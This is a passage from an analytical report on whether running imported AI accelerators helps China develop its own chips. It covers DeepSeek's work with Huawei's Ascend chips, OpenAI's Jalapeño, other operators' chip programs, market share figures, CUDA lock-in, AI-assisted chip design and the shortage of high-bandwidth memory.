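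Yu studied one server and one line of software versions, with models that strained the newest features, and expected later releases to fix some of the faults. Part of the trouble was that V4 was new. SemiAnalysis found that it initially ran badly on AMD's software and on one of Nvidia's own packages too.

In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training. The article described an exception, a project that had post-trained DeepSeek's V4, meaning that it trained the finished model further. The Shenzhen government said the project used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training usually takes far less computing than training a model from scratch.

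*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes what is probably the same project or a closely related one. With the published recipe, the Ascend chips did useful work at 11.67% of their theoretical speed. The team raised this to 34.22% by dividing the work differently and rewriting the slowest routines. DeepSeek had reached about 43% with V3 on H800s, but the figures are only roughly comparable because V4 is a different and more awkward model.

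The team's measurements could help designers begin to specify a new chip. Communication took 52% of the chips' working time, but sending tokens to experts took only 7.6%, because Huawei's network is fast. V4's attention routines left the arithmetic units mostly idle while the chip fetched scattered pieces of data. A designer could improve how the chip finds and moves small pieces of data, since adding arithmetic units would help very little.

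In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. Two of them, DeepGEMM for 8-bit arithmetic and DeepEP for communication in mixture-of-experts models, were first written for Nvidia's GPUs. Porting software in this way is the best-documented path from using imported hardware to improving the Chinese alternative. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can buy, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineering that makes the chips useful for them. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps 2027.

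By December DeepSeek was serving much of its commercial traffic on Ascend 950s, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the median wait for an answer to begin was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek reported these figures, and most of the input was already cached. DeepSeek also plans to train its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper. Training a leading model from scratch would be a much better test of Huawei's chips than inference or post-training.

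### AI agents that write the code

Moving a model off Nvidia's chips means rewriting its kernels, the small programs that each carry out a single operation. Programmers have been writing kernels in CUDA for almost two decades, but few examples exist for Ascend. AI agents are starting to do this work. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) tests agents that write an Ascend kernel, compile and run it, examine the errors and try again, keeping notes on what they learn. The agents' language models also ran on Ascend servers.

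The Shenzhen team built an agent to speed up V4's slowest kernels. Much of the difficulty is in cutting a large calculation into pieces that fit the chip's small, fast memory, so the agent uses a mathematical solver to choose their sizes rather than relying on trial and error alone.

Agents can also help with an entirely new chip. OpenAI wanted to run a DeepSeek model on its own accelerator but had no kernels for DeepSeek's compressed attention. Its coding agent, Codex, wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026).

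As agents improve, an operator's CUDA expertise should matter less when it changes chips, but checking the results is still difficult. Yu recommends comparing the new version with a trusted one, layer by layer, because many of the worst faults produce wrong outputs without crashing. The trusted version often runs on Nvidia's hardware, so a company can check its work on domestic chips with only a few imported GPUs, which it could rent.

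### A specification is not a chip

DeepSeek's engineers learned how to write a good chip specification. A specification covers which programs the chip has to run and how fast, how to divide limited silicon and electricity among arithmetic, memory and communication, and what the chip can do without.

Zhao and colleagues give a good example when they estimate how fast a network allows a model like V3 to write. Suppose each device holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts (the eight the router picked and one that every token uses) as about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a 50-gigabyte-a-second connection, every layer of the model needs:

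3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 billion bytes a second ≈ 121 microseconds

If the arithmetic takes as long as the communication, a model with 61 layers needs 14.8 milliseconds for each token and can't generate more than about 67 tokens a second. The same calculation for Nvidia's NVL72 rack, whose connections are 18 times as fast, gives about 1,200 tokens a second. DeepSeek didn't need to own the rack to make this theoretical estimate, which a chip designer can use to judge how much a faster network would speed up this type of model.

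Turning a specification into a chip is a separate job, usually called implementation. Engineers write the circuits in a hardware language, test them in simulation for months, lay out billions of transistors under the foundry's rules, and make sure signals arrive on time and the chip doesn't overheat. Then they design the package and find faults in the first samples. Nothing in DeepSeek's paper suggests that the company's staff can do this work, and they didn't need to.

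OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how a company can divide the two jobs. When OpenAI and the American chip company Broadcom announced a partnership in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that designing its own chips would let it build what it had learned from its models into the hardware. It unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it based the architecture on the programs and traffic it handles every day, while Broadcom turns the design into silicon and the Canadian company Celestica works on boards and racks. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

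OpenAI has its own chip architects, so it gave Broadcom more than a list of requirements. But those architects didn't learn chip design by running OpenAI's models. Richard Ho, who leads the group, previously worked for years on Google's accelerators.

OpenAI says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Either would be very fast. OpenAI told the analysts that AI had helped engineers shrink some of the arithmetic circuits by 8–10%, so the company's models now help a little with implementation too. In tests that OpenAI ran and the analysts partly checked in its laboratory, the chip was more energy-efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell. The analysts consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, and expected most of Jalapeño's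 production to come late in 2027.

### Eight operators and their chips

The table compares OpenAI with four other American operators and three Chinese ones.

| Operator | First accelerator of its own | Source of design skill | Factory | Setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, in use since 2015 | Own team; Broadcom | TSMC | No major ones reported |
| Amazon | Inferentia, 2019; Trainium, 2022 | Annapurna Labs, bought in 2015; later Marvell | TSMC | Few outside customers at first |
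| Microsoft | Maia 100, announced 2023 | Own team; Global Unichip | TSMC | Successor slipped from 2025 to 2026 |
| Meta | MTIA, announced 2023 | Own team; Broadcom | TSMC | Dropped an earlier chip in 2022 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, announced 2026 | Own team; Broadcom | TSMC | Too early to tell |
| Alibaba | Hanguang 800, announced 2019 | C-SKY, a chip designer bought in 2018 | TSMC; later reportedly a Chinese factory | Lost TSMC for advanced AI chips |
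| Baidu | Kunlun, in production from 2020 | Own team | Samsung at first | Lost foreign factories for advanced AI chips |
| ByteDance | None announced by early 2026 | Reportedly Broadcom | Reportedly TSMC, then Samsung | Years of reports without a product |

Google started designing its own AI chip, the TPU, before it had much experience with accelerators. In 2013 it estimated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centers to run the neural networks on ordinary processors. A team that included veteran chip designers had the first TPU running 15 months later. Google learned what chip it needed from its own programs, and would have learned much the same if it had never bought a GPU. Broadcom helped develop the TPUs and in April 2026 extended the partnership to 2031, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*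 (Deutscher, 2026).

Amazon got its chip designers by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that first made chips for networking and storage in Amazon's servers and later moved on to AI. For years Amazon had no leading AI model of its own to test its accelerators on. Anthropic, which originally relied on Nvidia's GPUs, now tunes its training for Amazon's Trainium accelerators, according to *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic's engineers also work with Annapurna's on the chip's software. This resembles the arrangement between DeepSeek and Huawei, except that Amazon can have its chips made at TSMC.

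Microsoft and Meta are the hardest cases to reconcile with the idea that experience with accelerators leads naturally to good chips. They run some of the largest clusters in the world, and Meta has published some of the best data on how such clusters fail. Yet both started designing chips later than Google and had more trouble. Meta abandoned its first inference chip after a small trial and spent billions of dollars on Nvidia's GPUs instead. Shan and colleagues describe both programs as having failed to get off the ground. That is a little harsh, since Meta uses its own chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Microsoft introduced a second Maia in January 2026. But neither had made a chip that rivaled the TPU as a general replacement for Nvidia's.

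Baidu announced its first custom accelerator chip in 2018 and Alibaba in 2019, long before they ran clusters of the size described earlier. Baidu had been building accelerators from reprogrammable chips since the early 2010s. Both companies kept designing chips after losing access to the most advanced foreign factories. In November 2024, under American pressure, TSMC stopped making AI chips for Chinese customers on its 7-nanometer and finer processes. Since then, Chinese operators have had to compete with Huawei for scarce domestic production capacity.

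### Operators that did not build

The Gulf states have money and a growing amount of imported hardware, but little chip design. The Emirati company G42 is building a very large data center for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has ordered accelerators from several American companies. Abu Dhabi's state investment fund owns most of a chip manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, and has made money by selling some of its shares. But the factories and their engineers are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and a planned factory in Abu Dhabi was never built. Since owning a foundry didn't bring chipmaking to the Emirates, running GPUs there seems unlikely to do so.

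Most of the Gulf's large AI data centers are also too new to have taught their operators much. Europe is a better test because its public research centers have run imported supercomputers for decades and have excellent engineers. Finland's LUMI has about 12,000 AMD accelerators and Germany's JUPITER about 24,000 from Nvidia. In 2018 the European Union started a program to develop its own processors, with about €80 million for the first phase. The main product, a general-purpose processor called Rhea1, went to TSMC only in 2025, about three years later than planned. The program has also produced test chips for an accelerator but nothing that could replace Nvidia's.

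European centers know a lot about what scientists need from a computer, and they helped write the requirements for Rhea1. But they buy a new machine every five or six years, often from a different supplier, and no center buys enough chips to pay for designing one. Rhea1's budget was also very small by industry standards.

### Experience or size?

The companies that design their own accelerators tend to be ones that run large clusters. Size is a simpler explanation for much of this pattern than the idea that running clusters teaches companies to design chips. Suppose an accelerator costs $500 million to design and $10,000 to make, while Nvidia charges $30,000 for a comparable one. A company that needs 10,000 accelerators would lose $300 million by designing its own, while one that needs 100,000 would save $1.5 billion. The companies with the most operating experience also have the best financial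 reason to design chips, and they can afford to hire people who know how.

The timing supports this explanation. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu all began designing chips before they had large clusters of accelerators, and they did it by hiring chip designers or buying chip design companies. Among the companies in the table, those with more operating experience didn't consistently make better chips or make them sooner.

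OpenAI is the best evidence that operating experience helps at all, because it knew its own workload in unusual detail and its first chip, Jalapeño, seems to be very good. But for years OpenAI ran its models mainly in Microsoft's data centers, so if that experience improved the chip, OpenAI gained it largely as a renter. A Chinese developer using a cluster in Malaysia could gain the same kind of knowledge, so keeping the hardware out of China wouldn't prevent that.

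ByteDance is the closest match to OpenAI in experience and money. Both run AI services for hundreds of millions of people and had large budgets. Reuters reported in June 2024 that ByteDance was working with Broadcom on a 5-nanometer AI chip for TSMC to make, at about the time OpenAI was hiring its chip team. Two years later OpenAI had working samples from TSMC, while ByteDance was reportedly still looking for a factory and had turned to Samsung. ByteDance never confirmed the Broadcom project, which may have had problems of its own. But after November 2024 TSMC could no longer make an advanced AI chip for ByteDance, though it could still make one for OpenAI.

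## Other ways access affects a domestic chip industry

Imported accelerators can help or hurt a country's chipmakers even if running them teaches nobody how to build chips. They compete with domestic chips for customers, and they influence which programming tools a country's developers learn. Engineers can also use them to design other chips.

### The argument over customers

Chipmakers rely on customers for money to develop the next design and feedback on the last one. The Trump administration hopes that Nvidia will draw buyers away from Chinese chipmakers and so deprive them of revenue and feedback, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei a bigger market in China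 and abroad, so Huawei will invest more. It recommends selling China very capable chips, though not the best ones.

This argument assumes that Chinese companies buy domestic chips when they can't get Nvidia's, and that the extra sales help domestic chipmakers improve. It also assumes that Beijing will let companies buy American chips freely once Washington does.

Khan and colleagues think that American chips such as the H200 would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei, because even Huawei's peak production would fall well short of Chinese demand. They also expect Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing rules, whatever Washington does. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029.

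In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that China had built strong industries in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. In his view, relaxing the controls on AI chips would only subsidize China's drive for self-sufficiency. His examples show that China can build an industry without a shortage, but a shortage might still speed up the process. High-speed rail is also an awkward example, because foreign companies taught Chinese factories to build the trains.

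### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of the Chinese market differ considerably. The table combines figures from *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, with figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

| Who estimated it | Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
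|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Before the export controls | About 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein, a brokerage firm | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

IDC counts chips, while Bernstein may have counted money or computing power, which would explain part of the difference. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34% share or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huang said Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero". The first sizable H200 deliveries came only in August. IDC's figure therefore probably includes weaker chips, old stock or chips that arrived unofficially.

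Some buyers do appear to have switched, based on IDC's figures. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down about 530,000, or 44%, from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before.

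However, the Chinese chipmakers don't seem to have been short of customers. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory became more expensive. Companies that feared losing buyers to Nvidia would have hesitated to do that. Cambricon had hoped to make half a million chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*), but IDC gives it 5% of a market of about two million, which is only 100,000 chips in six months. Popa attributes Cambricon's disappointing third-quarter sales to tight supply.

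So Khan and colleagues were right about 2026, when China could have absorbed many H200s without hurting Huawei. The administration's argument fits the earlier period better, when Chinese companies could buy what they liked. Nearly all of them bought Nvidia's chips, and domestic designers had few serious customers. That could happen again if imports were large enough. By IDC's figures, Chinese buyers take about four million accelerators of all kinds a year, so three million H200s would equal about three-quarters of a year's purchases, and most of them would be better than what Huawei sells.

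The second assumption, that extra sales help chipmakers improve, is partly true. Huawei can't immediately make more chips to fill extra orders if it can't get the memory. But higher prices bring in money that can pay for equipment and engineers, and Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. The shortage also helps CXMT, which can sell its HBM despite poor yields and learn from each batch.

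Beijing, however, now restricts which American chips companies can buy. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of two reduced-performance Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D. That November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects in the early stages of construction. The day after President Trump announced the H200 sales, the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security was considering asking buyers to explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs. In December 2025 McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to negotiate for a better chip. But Washington then approved the H200, a better chip, and by November 2026 about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import.

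Chinese officials therefore decide how much competition Huawei faces. They can let in enough American chips for the jobs Huawei's chips do badly, such as training, and keep the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. American sales can't deprive Huawei of customers unless these officials allow it, and they have no reason to.

Some customers also help Huawei more than others. Khan and colleagues concede that a complete American ban might lead Beijing to send Huawei's scarce chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who could improve Huawei's software much more than a government office could. But they point out that DeepSeek was already working with Huawei while DeepSeek owned Nvidia H800s, and had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* has since reported, citing two people familiar with the relationship, that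 DeepSeek is helping to shape Huawei's future chips. So Huawei is getting expert feedback from a company that also uses Nvidia's hardware.

### CUDA and the software written on top of it

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He was describing lock-in, which happens with CUDA because programmers who write for it produce libraries, examples and well-tested code that make it more attractive to the next programmer. A rival chipmaker has to offer enough to make up for that advantage.

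The lock-in exists, at least in training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for some years. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Tuning CUDA code takes up time that Chinese engineers could spend on Huawei's software, so imports do some harm to domestic chipmakers here.

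But lock-in weakens as a company grows. Rewriting software for another chip costs about the same whether the company owns a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, so a large developer can spread the cost over many chips. AI coding agents are also reducing that cost. The think tank CNAS argues that chip sales won't keep China dependent, and cites Anthropic's move to Amazon's chips.

Lock-in also requires a supplier that customers can rely on. Washington has restricted one Nvidia chip after another since 2022, and each restriction gave Chinese developers another reason to prepare an alternative. Beijing has added restrictions of its own. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 partly because they found Lutnick's remark insulting.

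Chinese programmers have begun to build their own layer above CUDA. When DeepSeek released an experimental model in September 2025, it published the kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, a programming language from Peking University. A programmer using TileLang describes a calculation and how to divide it into pieces, and a compiler turns the description into code for a particular chip. Developers can write a new kernel on an Nvidia GPU, where the tools are reliable, and later compile it for another chip that TileLang supports. In 2025 Huawei also promised to publish the source code of CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, so that outsiders could help improve it.

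A chipmaker could instead imitate CUDA closely, but that has risks. Nvidia's license forbids developers from decompiling programs built with its tools to run them on other companies' chips, although they can rewrite their own source code. An imitator would also have to keep up with every change Nvidia made, as Soviet computer makers had to follow IBM after copying its instruction set. A language like TileLang leaves Chinese chip designers freer to depart from Nvidia's approach, and the people who write it learned much of what they know on Nvidia's GPUs.

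### AI that helps design chips

The H200 contains circuits that an AI system designed. In 2022 Nvidia's researchers described PrefixRL, a program that learned by trial and error to lay out adders and similar arithmetic circuits. Its best 64-bit adders were 25% smaller than those of a leading commercial design tool and just as fast, and Nvidia put nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits into its Hopper generation of chips. Training PrefixRL for 64-bit adders took about 32,000 GPU-hours. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in August 2026 could do that much GPU work in a little over three hours, although PrefixRL also needed a great many ordinary processors to evaluate its designs.

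Google has used AI to decide where the larger blocks of a chip should go. It published the method, now called AlphaChip, in 2021, and other researchers disputed whether it beat human experts and commercial software. Google later reported that AlphaChip had placed 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three generations of its TPU, with wiring 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimized heavily, and Google adopted the change for a coming TPU. OpenAI reported a gain of similar size for its Jalapeño chip, with arithmetic circuits 8–10% smaller.

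Chinese researchers also use AI to design chips. In 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including Cambricon's co-founder Chen Yunji, reported that its system had designed a processor in under five hours. The processor was about as fast as an Intel 486, from 1989. The team later reported a design comparable to the Arm Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from 2012. Both are far simpler than an H200, but AI designed them with very little human involvement, whereas the American companies used AI to improve parts of chips that engineers were designing.

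All these systems try many designs and have software score each one for size, speed or wiring length. They work best where the score is quick and reliable. Finding every mistake in a new chip is harder. In a 2024 Wilson Research Group survey for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects produced a chip that worked as intended the first time. AI agents can write and run tests, but nobody can be sure that the tests cover everything.

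A few thousand GPUs would be enough for any of the published projects in AI-assisted chip design, and a company could rent them or use Chinese ones, so limits on the number of H200s would hardly slow this work in China. Chinese designers depend more on the software that simulates and checks a chip, because AI systems need it too. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate that market along with Siemens, whose design software business is largely American. The US government restricted their sales to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July as part of a trade truce.

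Accelerators can also help chip factories. Light blurs and distorts patterns as small as a chip's, so engineers calculate a distorted mask that will print the right shape. Nvidia says that 350 servers with H100 GPUs can do as much of this work as 40,000 servers with ordinary processors, and TSMC has adopted its software. These calculations are even more useful to a foundry without EUV machines, because it has to print its finest layers in several exposures and needs a mask for each. Mask calculation is probably the most direct way imported GPUs could improve Chinese manufacturing. The foundry's machines still have to align all those exposures, though, and each extra step can introduce defects.

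Software can't evaluate a manufacturing process nearly as well as it can evaluate a circuit, so engineers have to try changes on real wafers. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Engineers learn from measuring wafers along the way, but they have to wait about eight months to see how a change affects finished chips, and more computing power doesn't make the wafers move through production faster.

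### What limits Chinese production

The third premise in the argument that operating chips teaches a country to build them was that the knowledge operators gain is the knowledge the country lacks. Estimates of what holds back Chinese production are a good way to test it. In simplified form, the number of accelerators a company can finish is the smaller of two numbers:

- working processor dies ÷ dies per accelerator
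- working HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

The supply of processor dies was the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production for a while. Huawei got around it by stockpiling more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which summarizes a SemiAnalysis report. That stockpile supported most of Huawei's shipments, which SemiAnalysis put at 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and projected at 805,000 for 2025. The original report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast that SMIC would take over as the stockpile ran out. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below in 2026, and thought Huawei would need 20,000 at most.

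About 80 dies of the size Huawei uses fit on a wafer. At the 40% yield that the Financial Times reported in 2025, 20,000 wafers a month would give roughly 640,000 working dies. That is enough for 320,000 two-die accelerators a month, or nearly four million a year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 output at about 1.5 million accelerators, half of them with memory that is probably not HBM. SMIC may not have supplied that many wafers for Huawei's accelerators, since Cambricon and Huawei's phones also need them. But the difference is large enough to suggest that something other than dies is in short supply.

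Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the binding limit on Huawei's output and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

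Some Huawei customers now have to find the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their accelerators themselves. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that Huawei told customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. American rules forbid those companies to sell that memory to China. According to one broker in Shenzhen, the price of an HBM3E stack there rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the four stacks in one Ascend 950DT would cost about $16,000.

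The Information also described how some of the HBM stacks reach China. A chip design firm has packaging companies outside China attach foreign HBM to a processor too weak for anyone to want. Whether the package can be exported depends on the processor, so it can be shipped legally to Hong Kong, and couriers carry it across the border. Workshops then melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. Many stacks crack or warp during removal. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no quantities, but people probably wouldn't go to this much trouble if Chinese factories could supply the memory.

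*华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokerage research on the Chinese finance site 中财网, gives a contradictory account, in which Huawei has made a breakthrough in its own HBM. Brokers have an interest in good news about the companies they cover, but the summary still gives production capacity, rather than demand, as the main constraint on the 950DT.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to become the main limit after that. It expects the chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. Design knowledge could matter more then, depending on how much of the gap comes from design.

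SMIC's process is probably responsible for a large part of it. McGuire thinks the controls on equipment currently keep SMIC from going beyond 7 nanometers, and he ranks Huawei's recent chips among the most powerful ever made on such a process. Nvidia's last 7-nanometer accelerator, the A100 of 2020, did about 0.31 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic with one die. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 0.8 with two, or 0.4 per die. The comparison favors Huawei, because it had several more years to work on its design and Nvidia's chip also had to serve scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic. Still, Huawei's designers don't seem to lack basic knowledge.

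Chip performance still depends partly on design. Nvidia's H100 has about one and a half times as many transistors as the A100 but does more than three times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia gained a good deal from better design as well as from TSMC's finer process. Analysts disagree about how much progress Huawei has made. Some told the Associated Press that the Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 by certain measures, while Feith said that the first chip in the series, the 950PR, still lagged behind the H100.

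Operators could help most by narrowing the gap between a chip's speed on paper and its speed in use. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as the H100, although on paper it has about 80% of the H100's speed. If better software and advice from experienced operators closed that whole gap, each 910C would do about a third more useful work. Its owners would gain considerably, but the same improvement across Huawei's whole output would raise it only from just under 4% of Nvidia's to about 5%. More memory would help far more. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

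These estimates mostly concern Huawei, which has thousands of chip engineers, and smaller companies may be much shorter of good designers. Counts of wafers and memory stacks also don't measure whether companies have enough people. But people on both sides of the dispute over chip sales emphasize manufacturing. Feith told the Senate that chipmaking equipment might be the most important export control issue, because finished chips give China computing power now, while the equipment lets it make its own chips later. Phillips-Robins, who was much less alarmed about the H200, thought that a plan to take Huawei's customers would work best alongside tighter controls on the same equipment. Huawei has already designed the 960DT, but no Chinese factory can yet supply enough of the memory it needs.
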